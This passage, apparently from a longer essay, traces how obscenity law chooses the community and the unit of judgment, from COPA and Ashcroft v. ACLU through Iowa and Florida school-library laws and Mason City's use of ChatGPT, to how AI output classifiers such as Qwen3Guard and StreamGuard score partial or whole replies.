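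In *Virtual Community Standards*, an article about the prosecution, Godwin warned that a conservative place like Memphis might dictate what bulletin boards carried from New York to San Francisco. The membership form makes his warning less convincing for the Milpitas board, but a free web page has no such form. The case also doesn't prove that Memphis and Milpitas had different standards, because the files included depictions of bestiality and incest, which a California jury might have condemned too.

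### How the strictest community can decide for everyone

Suppose that everyone agrees on how offensive a work is, so it has a single score *S*(*w*), but each community *j* has its own threshold *t*ⱼ. A publisher who cannot choose where the work goes is safe everywhere only if

*S*(*w*) ≤ the lowest *t*ⱼ.

This is the Hicklin test with communities in place of readers. It matters only for works that are lawful in some communities but not in others. The four towns in the discussion of *Miller* tolerated scores up to 30, 45, 60 and 80, so for them it matters only for works scoring above 30 and up to 80.

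Adding communities can lower the lowest threshold for condemning a web page but never raise it. The United States has 94 federal court districts. If a jury in each had a 2 percent chance of condemning a certain page, and the juries' views were independent, the chance that at least one would condemn it would be about 85 percent. Real juries have a lot in common, which lowers the risk, but a prosecutor can choose to file in a district where conviction is likely, which raises it. A cautious publisher may remove the page, the reaction Brennan predicted in *Jacobellis*.

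### Two attempts by Congress

Congress first tried to keep online pornography from children in the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which covered "indecent" and "patently offensive" messages. The Supreme Court struck down most of that law in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), partly because the most easily offended community would set the standard for everyone. For example, the Court said, a parent who emailed birth control information to a seventeen-year-old at college might break the law if people in the college town disapproved, even if nobody in the family's home town did.

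The Child Online Protection Act of 1998, or COPA, was narrower, covering only commercial material on the web that was "harmful to minors". It defined minors as people under seventeen. Its definition of harmful material adapted the Miller test, with prurience and offensiveness judged "with respect to minors" and serious value judged "for minors". The penalties included a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. A site had a defence if it required a credit card or an adult access code, so the law would mainly have determined which pages adults had to identify themselves to see.

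The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the day after President Clinton signed the Act. The other plaintiffs included bookshops, the magazine *Salon*, a condom retailer and a website about gynaecology. A district judge blocked the law in 1999, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the block in 2000. It reasoned that web publishers could not keep their pages out of any particular place, so community standards would make all of them follow the standards of the "most puritan" community in the country. The parties had hardly mentioned this argument.

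### Five opinions in 2002

In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to set aside the Third Circuit's ruling. The eight justices held that the reference to community standards did not by itself make COPA *overbroad* (restricting far more speech than it could justify), but they agreed on little else. The law stayed blocked while the lower court considered the rest of it.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main opinion, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia joined all of it. Thomas relied on *Hamling v. United States* (1974), about obscene mail, and *Sable v. FCC* (1989), about telephone sex lines. Both held that a sender who reaches many communities must obey the standards of each. Thomas thought the same rule should apply online, and that a publisher who wanted to be judged only by tolerant communities could use a medium that reached only them. He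 also expected local differences to matter little, because COPA exempted work with serious value for minors, and under *Pope* value does not depend on local opinion. The challengers had not produced any exhibit that would be lawful in one community and unlawful in another.

That lack of examples seriously weakened the challenge. Thomas's advice to use another medium was less persuasive, because a small publisher might have no other affordable way to reach readers.

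Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the challengers had not proved their case. They had cited material on sex education, which she said has scientific value for minors, and on adoption by same-sex couples, which she said would hardly seem prurient anywhere. But she expected differing local standards to be a problem in later cases, especially those about material for adults, and she wanted a national standard for the internet. Burger had called such a standard unascertainable in *Miller*. O'Connor replied that if jurors could apply a standard for all of California, from Berkeley to Bakersfield, they could apply one for the whole country.

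Justice Stephen Breyer also favoured a national standard, but he thought COPA itself set one. A House committee had written that "community" meant American adults in general and was not a geographic term. Any other reading, Breyer thought, would give the most puritan places "a heckler's Internet veto".

Both justices accepted that jurors told to apply a national standard would still draw on local experience. Suppose the national threshold is 55 and jurors in each of the four towns settle halfway between that and their town's own threshold. The thresholds become 42.5, 50, 57.5 and 67.5. The instruction helps, because a website is now safe up to 42.5 instead of 30, but the strictest town still sets the limit. The most tolerant town now rejects films scoring between 67.5 and 80 it used to accept.

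Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, doubted that a national standard would solve the problem, for the same reason. He thought the Third Circuit's worry was real and might prove decisive. People can choose where to send mail, but on the web it was cheap to reach the whole world and expensive or impossible to reach only one area. A publisher in an avant-garde town might want to speak only to the neighbours, yet an "eavesdropper" in a traditional one could become "the arbiter of propriety on the Web". Kennedy still voted to send the case back, because a court had to work out what the law covered before anyone could tell how much speech the differences between communities would affect.

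Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that community standards originally protected speakers from the most easily offended people. They also protected audiences, who could settle among neighbours with similar tastes. He argued that people cannot separate themselves this way online, so a community that gets rid of some material for itself also removes it from the rest of the internet.

Stevens was worried about advertisements, online diaries and chat rooms with content that most of the country would accept but that had no serious value for minors, rather than hard-core pornography, which he assumed every community would find obscene. His examples partly answer Thomas, because a page can be harmless and still lack serious value. Thomas replied that Stevens's evidence consisted of anecdotes about works such as *Brave New World* and *The Catcher in the Rye*, which COPA would probably not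 have covered.

### What counts as the whole of a website

Kennedy, writing for himself and two other justices, also asked what unit jurors should judge. COPA required them to take material "as a whole", but the whole might be a single image, the page it appears on, the entire site or a group of linked sites. Kennedy called this the *denominator* question, because jurors cannot say how much of something is offensive until they know how much there is. If a photography museum's site has one nude among its pictures, for example, jurors might judge the nude alone or the entire site.

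| Unit | Pictures in the unit | Share taken up by the nude |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 1 | 100% |
| A page of 20 pictures | 20 | 5% |
| A site of 500 such pages | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Ten linked sites of that size | 100,000 | 0.001% |

American law does not decide cases by percentages, but the table shows how easily the choice of unit could determine whether the nude dominates. Applying the whole-work rule to the smallest unit amounts to judging an excerpt. If the largest unit counted as the work, hardly anything could be obscene, because a pornographer could link to the complete works of Shakespeare. The link would serve the same purpose as the quotation from Voltaire that the Court refused to credit in *Kois*. Kennedy noted that everything on the web is connected to everything else, so links do not show where a work ends.

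The choice also mattered for the plaintiffs, several of whom had large sites with only a little material that might break the law. The Attorney General said they had nothing to fear, but the district judge disagreed because the Act punished any communication that "includes" harmful material.

A novel has a first page and a last one, but a search engine can send someone straight to a single photograph, and that person may never see the rest of the museum. Justice Pierce had made a similar point in Boston about the child who finds the bad pages of *An American Tragedy* and stops reading. Online, this behaviour is normal for adults too, so most visitors may see only a small part of what a publisher designed as a whole.

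### The Third Circuit's answer

In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Third Circuit decided that COPA judged material by the smallest unit, the individual item. The Act defined harmful material as "any communication, picture, image", article, recording, writing or other matter that met the three-part test, so the court concluded that Congress must have meant each item to be treated as a whole. This reading counted against the law because the First Amendment requires courts to consider context.

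The judges wrote that a sexual image might not seem prurient within a collection of Renaissance art, but COPA would have a jury judge it alone. They also cited a California photography museum whose introductory page showed a nude by Lucien Clergue among pictures by other photographers. Their third example was the Safer Sex Institute's website, which explained in six steps how to use a condom, with four drawings, three of which showed a penis. Each drawing might look harmful to minors without the instructions beside it.

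The judges could have treated a web page as a "writing" or as "other matter of any kind", which would have made the drawings and the instructions one unit. But they declined to rewrite the law to save it, and they had little reason to try because they had found other problems in the Act. For instance, "minor" covered everyone from infants to sixteen-year-olds, and a publisher could not know which age to have in mind.

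The judges were interpreting one statute, so they did not say which unit a better law should use. Their examples mostly compare an image with its page. The removal test from the *Oz* appeal supports judging the condom drawings with their page, because the instructions would be worse without them. The test gives a different result for another of the court's examples, a medical website with a fortnightly column on sex. The site could drop the column and still be a good medical site, so a jury could reasonably judge the column separately.

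The court could no longer strike down COPA for its community standards alone, but it held that those standards made the law's other faults worse. On its reading, the law applied the strictest community's standards to the worst item, which is close to the harshest combination of unit and audience. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept the law blocked and sent the case back for a trial with current facts about technology. The government lost again in 2008, in the Third Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey*, and COPA never took effect.

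### Kilbride and Little

COPA's failure left ordinary obscenity law in force online, and appeals courts disagreed about which community's standards applied. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kilbride* (2009) concerned two men who had sent bulk emails advertising adult websites. In *United States v. Little* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit heard the appeal of Paul Little, a California pornographer whom a jury in Tampa, Florida, had convicted.

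| | *Kilbride* | *Little* |
|---|---|---|
| Place of trial | Arizona | Florida |
| Standard for online material | National | Local |
| Reading of *Ashcroft* | Most justices had serious doubts about local standards online | The remarks in favour of a national standard were not part of the ruling |
| Force as precedent | Binding within the Ninth Circuit | Unpublished, so not binding on later panels |
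| Convictions | Upheld | Upheld |

The Ninth Circuit was right that six justices saw a problem with local standards online. But only O'Connor and Breyer argued for a national standard, so the Eleventh Circuit had good reason to say that the Supreme Court never adopted one.

The national standard has a better argument from principle. Blackman (2009), in *Is Internet Obscenity Based On National or Community Standards?*, asked whether the Constitution has a "geography clause" that gives rights different meanings in different places. According to *Internet Obscenity Conviction Requires Assessment of National Community Standards* (2009), on Eric Goldman's blog, the Ninth Circuit had reached the only logical result for a medium where people's locations cannot be reliably established, whether or not the court had read *Ashcroft* correctly.

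The defendants who won the new rule did not benefit from it. According to FindLaw's *US v. Kilbride* (2009), the trial judge should have told the jury to use a national standard, but the omission was not plain error. The Ninth Circuit (2012) likewise upheld the conviction of a defendant named Maldonado, whose jury had applied the standards of counties in the Eastern District of California. It did so because the law had been "highly unsettled" before *Kilbride*.

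*Kilbride* does not fully protect a website in California either. If the site's pages reach Florida, a prosecutor can try to bring the case there, where the Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind the judge. The strictest-community problem then applies to courts of appeal as well as to juries.

### A bill without community standards

Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Mary Miller of Illinois proposed a different solution in May 2025, when they introduced the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act. *New Legislation Seeks to Outlaw Pornography* (2025), an article on the conservative news site The Washington Stand, quotes part of its definition. The bill covers pictures, films and other visual depictions, so a chatbot's prose would fall outside it. It keeps the tests for prurient interest and serious value, with the material "taken as a whole". But it drops community standards and replaces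 the patent offensiveness test with a test of whether the depiction is objectively intended to arouse.

Lee's office argued in *Sen. Lee Introduces the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2022), a release about an earlier version of the bill, that the Miller test has serious problems online. In *Lee Bill Establishes Obscenity Definition Across States* (2025), Lee blamed "hazy and unenforceable legal definitions" for the spread of extreme pornography to children. A single definition would at least give a website one text to follow.

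Mchangama and Kazaryan, who study free speech, objected that the bill would let the federal government police speech according to subjective values. The *Miller* test also depends on values, but it uses those of the jury's community, while the bill would rely more on those of Congress. *Miller* held only that the Constitution does not require a national standard, so Metro Weekly overstated the ruling when it objected that *Miller* had rejected one. A stronger legal objection is that *Miller* allows a ban only on patently offensive material, and a court might strike down a law that omitted that requirement.

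Under the bill, jurors would still have to decide whether a film appeals to a prurient interest, and to do that they would have to imagine someone it appeals to. If the law named no community, they might well imagine their own neighbours or themselves.

The Senate sent Sen. Mike Lee's bill, his third attempt, to its Commerce Committee. The Advocate's *Republican Sen. Mike Lee's pornography ban is moving forward in the Senate* described the bill as advancing, but such referrals are routine. 404 Media described it in 2026 as stalled.

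### One model, many places

An AI company that serves one model worldwide under one content policy can create the same problem without any law requiring it. If the massacre chapter would cause an outcry in one country, the easiest response is to have the model write milder chapters for everyone. The difference between countries may be real, since cross-cultural studies of raters find disagreement about what is offensive. But novelists in tolerant countries would get the milder chapter too, and might never learn why.

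The comparison with a 1990s website fails mainly because tailoring content to each visitor now costs much less. Such a website showed everyone the same page, and finding out where each visitor lived was expensive or impossible. A chatbot writes a new reply for each request, often for a user with an account. The company can usually estimate the user's country from the internet connection or payment details, then give the model a different instruction or change the classifier's threshold for that reply. Someone still has to test each setting and correct mistakes about location. Fifty countries with three age groups each would need 150 settings, though the company could group similar countries.

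In this respect the company is more like the couple in Milpitas than like *Salon*. The couple had the Memphis member's address on a form, and the Sixth Circuit held them responsible for what they did with it. By the same reasoning, a company that could separate its users but gives them all the strictest setting is responsible for that choice, because the technology doesn't require it.

Kennedy's eavesdropper is also less of a problem, because someone in a strict town who never asks for a massacre scene is unlikely to see one unless another user shares it.

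Still, a company that can vary its answers by place has to decide whether it should. Location is a poor guide to taste, since a war novelist may live in a strict town. Where the law allows it and the only risk is offence, the company could let adults choose their own settings. That would restore the sorting that Stevens thought the internet had destroyed, without requiring anyone to move.

Such settings work less well if users have to prove who they are first. In 2003, the Third Circuit worried that many adults would give up lawful material rather than identify themselves. The Supreme Court has since accepted age checks for pornographic sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but someone with an embarrassing medical question might still decide not to ask a chatbot if they had to identify themselves.

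## School library laws that return to the excerpt, and a district that asked ChatGPT

Several American states have recently passed laws that remove a book from school libraries if any part of it describes sex, regardless of the rest of the book. In Florida, a high school junior in Orange County could not get Jack Kerouac's *On the Road* from the school library, and a senior in Volusia County could not get Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye*. Schools had removed both because passages in them violated a 2023 law, HB 1069, according to *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The state counted more than 700 removals in the 2023–24 school year, according to a Miami Herald opinion piece, *Judge’s ruling on Florida book law protects students’ right to read*.

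### What the two laws prohibit

HB 1069 lets any parent or county resident object to a book that "depicts or describes sexual conduct". The school must take the book off the shelves within five school days and keep it off until the district resolves the objection. Iowa's SF 496, also from 2023, requires no objection. It allows only "age-appropriate" material in school libraries, and material with any description of a sex act doesn't qualify. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, notes in *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins* (2026) that state law lists six kinds of sex act.

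| | Miller test | HB 1069 (Florida) | SF 496 (Iowa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What condemns a work | Prurient appeal, patent offensiveness and lack of serious value, all together | Depicting or describing "sexual conduct" | "Descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act" |
| Unit | The whole work, for prurience and value | Any passage | Any passage |
| Audience | The average adult, and a reasonable person for value | Students, with the school board deciding which grades a book is unsuitable for | All students, from kindergarten to twelfth grade |
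| Can merit save the work? | Yes | No, though some required courses are exempt | No, though religious texts are exempt |
| Consequence | Criminal conviction | Removal from the library | Removal, and penalties for staff who do not comply |

Under the state laws, unlike *Miller*, an explicit passage is enough by itself, and it does not have to be offensive. Let *d*(*p*) be 1 if passage *p* describes a sex act and 0 if it doesn't. A book fails if

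the highest *d*(*p*), over all its passages, is 1.

A tender paragraph about a married couple and a pornographic one both score 1, and nothing else in the book affects the result.

Florida's law is slightly less strict than this formula. When a board finds that a book describes sexual conduct, it must withdraw the book only from the grades for which it is unsuitable, so a high school might get the book back. Iowa, by contrast, applies the same rule to five-year-olds and eighteen-year-olds.

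*Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books* (Jensen, 2026), a newsletter by a strong critic of the law, reports that Iowa exempts the Bible and other religious texts. The exemption suggests that legislators knew a rule about passages would catch books they wanted to keep. Judge Andrews had made the same point about the Bible in *Halsey*. The law protects scripture because of the kind of book it is, but doesn't exempt any novel.

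### Opposite rulings in Florida and Iowa

Six publishers, five authors, two parents and the Authors Guild challenged HB 1069. In August 2025 Judge Carlos Mendoza held that the ban on describing sexual conduct was "overbroad and unconstitutional". He reasoned, in a passage quoted in *HB 1069 Key Takeaways*, that another clause already covered everything a state could ban as obscene for children. The description clause could therefore add only books that were not obscene. Publishers Weekly reported in *Freedom to Read Advocates Cheer Decision in PRH v. Gibson* that Mendoza listed 23 removed titles in his order and found none obscene. The Florida Phoenix quotes his complaint that the law's undefined terms let parents object under an "I know it when I see it" approach, Justice Stewart's phrase in *Jacobellis*.

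Florida's main defence was that choosing library books is the state's own speech, which the First Amendment does not limit. *Penguin Random House LLC, et al. v. Gibson, et al*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE, describes the state's message as being that the books on the shelves are "appropriate literary material for the K-12 audience".

Mendoza's order rejected this argument partly because of the excerpt rule. An appeals court had earlier let Miami Beach remove a painting from a city exhibition, treating the choice as the city's speech, but the city manager in that case had looked at the whole painting. HB 1069 required removal for a single reference whatever the book's "holistic value", so Mendoza thought that a removal expressed no judgment about the book. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because a state that keeps every sex scene out of its school libraries is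 expressing a fairly clear view about sex scenes. Mendoza's stronger point was that parents had started many of the removals, which makes them hard to describe as government speech.

The books did not return immediately after the ruling, according to School Library Journal's *Court Victory Inspires Hope But Creates No Immediate Change*. Florida appealed in September, and 21 other states supported it in the Arkansas Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). At the hearing in April 2026, the state accepted that its argument would let it remove an award-winning book for one sentence about sex, and that a state could stock only Republican authors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

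In October 2026, in a separate case, a divided panel of the same court held that Florida board members must testify about why they removed particular books, according to Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says*. A board that relied on HB 1069 could cite a page from the book as its reason.

Judge Stephen Locher blocked the library rule in Iowa's law in December 2023. The Eighth Circuit lifted that order in August 2024 because he had not compared the law's lawful and unlawful uses in the way a new Supreme Court decision required. But the court rejected the government-speech argument, as Publishers Weekly reported in *Appeals Court Delivers a Mixed Decision in Iowa Book Banning Case* (2024). The judges said that if the state was speaking through such a varied collection, it was "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". Locher blocked the rule again in 2025.

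On 6 April 2026 the Eighth Circuit lifted the second order too. This time it treated a school library as part of the curriculum. Under *Hazelwood v. Kuhlmeier* (1988), a school may control speech that seems to carry its approval if its reasons are "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns". The judges thought keeping sexual content from students easily met this standard. Locher had accepted that if *Hazelwood* applied, a legislature could ban such content from school libraries altogether. The appeal was only about whether the publishers were likely to win, so the case went back to Locher for a full decision.

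Florida also relies on a 1988 Supreme Court case, but two of the Eleventh Circuit judges hinted that it might not directly apply, according to Caulder (2026), *11th Circ. Mulls Whether High Court Ruling Backs Book Ban*. Judges can disagree because the Supreme Court never settled the matter. When the Court considered school library removals in 1982, four justices would have forbidden removals based on viewpoint, four would have allowed them, and the ninth saw no need to decide, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

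The two courts also differ on whether it matters that a student can get the book somewhere else. The Eighth Circuit thought it did, since the student can still read a removed book at home. Mendoza disagreed, reasoning that a state cannot excuse suppressing speech in one place because it is available in another. Neither answer shows that one passage is a good measure of a novel. The Eighth Circuit held only that Iowa may probably judge books by a single passage in its own schools.

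Missouri's Supreme Court may be the next to rule on such a law. The state's 2022 law made it a crime for school employees to give students what it defined as explicit sexual material, and schools pulled hundreds of books. A judge found the law unconstitutional in 2025, and the Supreme Court heard arguments in September 2026, as Kellogg (2026) reports in *Missouri Supreme Court to decide legality of statute that prompted removal*.

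### Children, local control and rules that staff can apply

Children will certainly see the books in a school library, while in most obscenity cases a court has to guess whether they will see a book. The states therefore have a better reason than Cockburn had to consider young readers. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that parents should not have to worry about "inappropriate sexual materials" at school. Her concern supports keeping explicit books away from young children more than it supports Iowa's single rule for every grade. Elementary and high schools usually have separate libraries, so a state could easily set different rules for them.

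Both sides claim to defend control over collections, which for the states means control by elected legislators. The publishers' lawyer told the Eighth Circuit that Iowa had taken authority away from school officials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Publishers Face 8th Circuit Doubts in School Book-Removal Appeal* (2026). Florida districts used to evaluate a whole book before deciding on an objection, as Legal Newsline notes, but the new law took most of that judgment away from them.

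The states' remaining argument is that staff need a rule they can apply. The Eighth Circuit called Iowa's restrictions "neither amorphous nor unreasonable" because the law defines each sex act. But defining the acts does not settle how much detail a sentence needs before it *describes* one. In the Florida case, the publishers argued that a single sentence in which characters "made love" could be enough, according to School Library Journal's *Victory for Freedom to Read in Penguin Random House v. Gibson*.

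Iowa schools' actions since April suggest that the rule is less clear than the judges thought. Jensen reports that at least nine districts removed George Orwell's *1984*, that Johnston, a suburb of Des Moines, removed more than 210 titles, and that books forbidden in one district stay on the shelves in another. The figures come from a group that campaigns against removals, and the lists would differ even under a clear rule because libraries own different books. Still, staff have good reason to remove doubtful books, because the law can penalize a librarian for wrongly keeping a book but not for wrongly removing one.

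A rule about context can be unworkable too. In 2023 Texas required booksellers to do a "contextual analysis" of all the library material they sold to schools and rate each book. They had to weigh several factors that the law called "highly fact-specific", and the state's education agency could overrule them. A federal judge blocked the law, as JURIST reported in *Federal judge blocks enforcement of Texas law restricting books in schools* (2023). Reading one disputed book carefully is reasonable, but few booksellers could do that for their whole stock.

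### What Mason City asked ChatGPT

In August 2023 the school district in Mason City, Iowa, had to apply SF 496 before students came back. Assistant superintendent Bridgette Exman said teachers were nervous because the state had given no clear guidance on which books to restrict. No parent had challenged a book in the district for at least twenty years, according to District Administration's *How this Iowa district deployed AI to ban 19 books*. Exman said staff had "more important things to do" than work out how to protect children from books.

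The complaint about time was fair, since reading fifty 90,000-word novels at 250 words a minute would take one person 300 hours. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I. to Help Determine Which Books*, staff began with lists of books challenged elsewhere and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex. Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, puts the final list at about fifty titles, but the district put it at just over forty.

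For each title, staff asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" They removed every book for which the answer was yes, according to *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why* (Hagy, 2023). The nineteen removed books included Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and *Friday Night Lights*, a nonfiction book about high school football.

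*School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*, in Popular Science, brought the story wider attention. The magazine also put the question to ChatGPT again, and Mashable reports that ChatGPT confirmed only four of the nineteen books. If it had answered at random, saying yes as often as it did in Mason City, it should have confirmed seven to nine. The model may have changed between the two tests, or the testers may have worded the question or read vague answers differently. Whatever the reason, a method that gives such different results is a poor basis for removing a book.

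Staff also gave ChatGPT only the titles, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the books in training, which probably included reviews and complaints from people who wanted them banned. Reputation had helped *Ulysses* in court, but here a bad reputation put a book on the list and may also have shaped ChatGPT's answer.

Staff did not give ChatGPT Iowa's definition of a sex act either, at least in the question they reported. The state's defence of the law depends on that definition, but the model had to use its own interpretation of the term.

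### How the wording fixes the unit

A model that made no factual mistakes, given the full text of every book and the legal definition, would still have applied the excerpt rule. The word "contain" makes one passage decisive, regardless of what else is in the book. A better model might even have led the district to remove more books, because it would find brief descriptions that a weaker one missed.

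Other questions about the same novel would set a different unit.

| Question | What decides the answer | What could change a "yes" to a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the book contain a description of a sex act? | Any one passage | Only cutting every such passage |
| Is the book mainly about sex? | The balance of the whole book | More material on other subjects |
| Could the author cut the sex scenes without harming the book? | Each scene's place in the story | A plot or theme that depends on them |

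The second question resembles Augustus Hand's test of dominance, and the third his test of relevance.

When Mashable tried the question, ChatGPT tended to give a roundabout reply that explained the book's importance and put the sex in context. Under Mason City's procedure, only the "yes" counted, so that explanation could not affect the decision.

The legislature, not the district, had decided that one description was enough, and the district's question followed the statute almost word for word. Staff can be blamed for trusting a model that had not read the books, but they would not have learned what Iowa law required by asking about literary merit.

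### Asking about the whole book

*The Handmaid's Tale* is about a regime that forces fertile women to bear children for its officials. A whole-work question about it might read:

> Here is the complete text of *The Handmaid's Tale*. A high school library is deciding whether to keep it for students aged fourteen to eighteen. Using the attached legal definition, list every passage that describes a sex act, with its page number, and explain what each one contributes to the novel. Then consider the novel as a whole. Does it appeal mainly to a shameful or morbid interest in sex? Does it have serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for students of this age? Give the strongest argument against your conclusion.

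The model needs the full text because it cannot weigh a scene against the rest of a book from a summary. The ChatGPT of 2023 could not have read a whole novel at once, but current models can. Page numbers let a librarian check that the passages exist, which a bare "yes" does not. The students' ages specify which readers the book should be judged for, which Mason City left out of its question.

The model needs some information from outside the novel. Reviews would help it judge literary value, but critics write mostly for adults. Teachers who have taught the book know more about how teenagers respond to it. A librarian would still have to decide how much literary value is enough to justify a scene, given how explicit it is.

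In Iowa, even an excellent answer would not keep the book in the library, because the first passage on the model's list would be enough to remove it. A Florida school board could at least use the answer to decide which grades should have the book.

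## Output classifiers: scoring a sentence, a reply or a conversation

In Mason City, the wording of one question meant that any single passage could decide the outcome. How much text an output classifier judges at once depends first on how much the company's software sends it.

OpenAI's Moderation API is a classifier that other companies can call from their own software. It returns a score from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen categories, such as harassment and graphic violence, and uses hidden thresholds to mark each category as flagged or not (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026, *Test-Time Safety Alignment*). In their experiments, Saglam and Kalogerias kept only the highest of the thirteen scores and cut each reply off at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They thought a short sample was enough because any harmful stretch of text would push the score to its limit.

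If they are right, the API comes close to applying the excerpt rule even when it receives a complete text, and the massacre paragraph could set the score for the novelist's whole chapter. They gave this as a reason for a shortcut and did not test it on long works. But sending a classifier more text doesn't guarantee that it will judge the work as a whole.

| What the classifier receives | When it can rule | What it can miss |
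|---|---|---|
| The reply so far | While the model is writing | Everything that comes later |
| The finished reply | When the model stops | What the user asked for |
| The reply and its prompt | When the model stops | Earlier turns |
| The whole conversation | After each turn | One bad item among many good ones |

### Two versions of Qwen3Guard

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes two classifiers built by Alibaba's Qwen team, one for finished text and one for text that is still being generated. The classifier for finished text is a language model that receives a written policy and the dialogue, then labels only the latest message as safe, controversial or unsafe and identifies the type of harm. This is much like a juror reading a whole novel and then ruling on a single chapter.

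"Controversial" covers text whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. A company can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. Neither mode was more accurate on every test set. The team measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text. On one set of test prompts, the largest model scored 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. On another set, with more permissive labels, it scored 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode.

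More context may not help the novelist, because the policy's definition of violent content includes depictions of violence and doesn't mention fiction. A classifier could process the entire chapter, detect the soldier's remorse and still correctly label the chapter as depicting violence.

The streaming version scores every token as the chatbot produces it. To train it, the team had to find where the harm begins in a harmful reply:

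1. They started with a reply that already had an unsafe or controversial label as a whole.
2. They cut the reply off after each token and had several language models write possible endings.
3. They checked whether the full-text classifier objected to at least 85 percent of the completed versions.
4. They asked another model whether the text up to the cut was already unsafe, without guessing what would follow.
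5. They took the first token that passed both checks as the start of the harm, and gave every later token the same label.

The training labels therefore start from a judgment of the whole reply, but the streaming classifier has to score the reply before it is complete. Under step 5, nothing after the harmful point can redeem the reply.

In use, the classifier flags a reply once two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Its F1 score is about two points lower on average when it works from partial text. Annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 replies, since they seldom agree on an exact token. The classifier's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in about 86 percent of the replies.

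The main advantage of the streaming version is that it needs less computation, because it processes each token only once. If a company instead ran the full-text version on everything written so far after every 32 tokens, a reply of 3,200 tokens would require 100 checks. Those checks would process 161,600 tokens in total, about fifty times the length of the reply.

### Why a streaming filter cannot wait for the ending

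A streaming filter is meant to stop harmful words before the user reads them, so it has to judge a reply before it is complete. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) tried to improve these early judgments in *Predict, Don't React*. Their classifier, StreamGuard, uses the prompt and the text so far to estimate how harmful the finished reply is likely to be.

For each partial reply in the training data, four language models wrote four endings each. A judge, the strict full-text version of Qwen3Guard, scored the sixteen completed replies from 0 to 1, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average:

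*v* = (*O*₁ + *O*₂ + … + *O*₁₆) / 16,

where *O*ᵢ is the score of the reply with ending *i*. If the judge gives four versions a score of 1 and the other twelve a score of 0, the target is 0.25.

A forecast can be harsher than a judgment of the existing words, because a harmless opening gets a high harm score if it usually leads somewhere harmful. It can also be more lenient when most stories that begin like the novelist's are acceptable as wholes. But that depends on who judges the stories, since a judge that rejects any depiction of violence would make the score high however they ended.

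Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions on the worst of the sixteen endings and on the mildest. They counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of the first harmful sentence. They measured false flags on harmless replies that share vocabulary with harmful ones.

| Training target | Harmful replies stopped on time | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ending | 95.1% | 6.8% |
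| Average ending | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Mildest ending | 82.5% | 4.1% |

Choosing whether to judge a reply by its worst possible ending or its average one resembles obscenity law's choice between the most susceptible reader and the average reader. Judging by the worst ending stops a few more harmful replies but flags about 50% more harmless ones.

With the average target, StreamGuard missed 4.9 percent of the harmful replies altogether, compared with 7.9 percent for the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size. But both results come from the Qwen Team's 813 marked replies, and in 91 percent of those the harm starts in the first sentence. They are therefore weak evidence of how either classifier would handle a story in which the killing comes halfway through and the remorse later.

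Most of the obscenity cases concerned works already published or sold. American courts have been more suspicious of censorship before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court considered a law that made cinemas submit every film to a state board before showing it. The Court held that the board had to prove a film was unprotected and go to court quickly if it wanted to stop the showing. One reason was that a person whose job is to censor may care less about free expression than a judge.

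Like Maryland's film censors, a streaming filter acts before publication, but the censors could watch the whole film. The judges who convicted the editors of *The Little Review* are a closer comparison, since they ruled on part of *Ulysses* while Joyce was still writing it. Joyce finished the novel, and a later court could read all of it. When a filter stops a chatbot partway through a reply, the rest is never generated, so nobody can check whether the ending would have justified the part that triggered the filter.

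The First Amendment does not bind private companies, and stopping a reply does much less harm than banning a film. Still, a company could measure how often its filter stops replies that people would have cleared after reading them in full. It could let the model finish a sample of stopped replies out of the user's sight, then have people judge the complete versions.

### How length multiplies false flags

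Suppose a classifier applies the excerpt rule to a story. Let *p* be the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless segment, and *n* the number of segments. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless story gets at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Even an error rate of one in a thousand segments would give a 300-segment story a 26 percent chance of at least one false flag, and a 1,000-segment story a 63 percent chance.

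Real errors are rarely independent, since a classifier that misclassifies one paragraph of a battle scene will probably misclassify the next. If false flags come in runs averaging *k* segments, a story has about *np*/*k* runs, and the chance of at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−*np*/*k*). Errors may also occur mostly in certain kinds of story. All four rows below have the same average error rate per segment.

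| How the errors fall | 300 segments | 1,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 26% | 63% |
| In runs of five | 6% | 18% |
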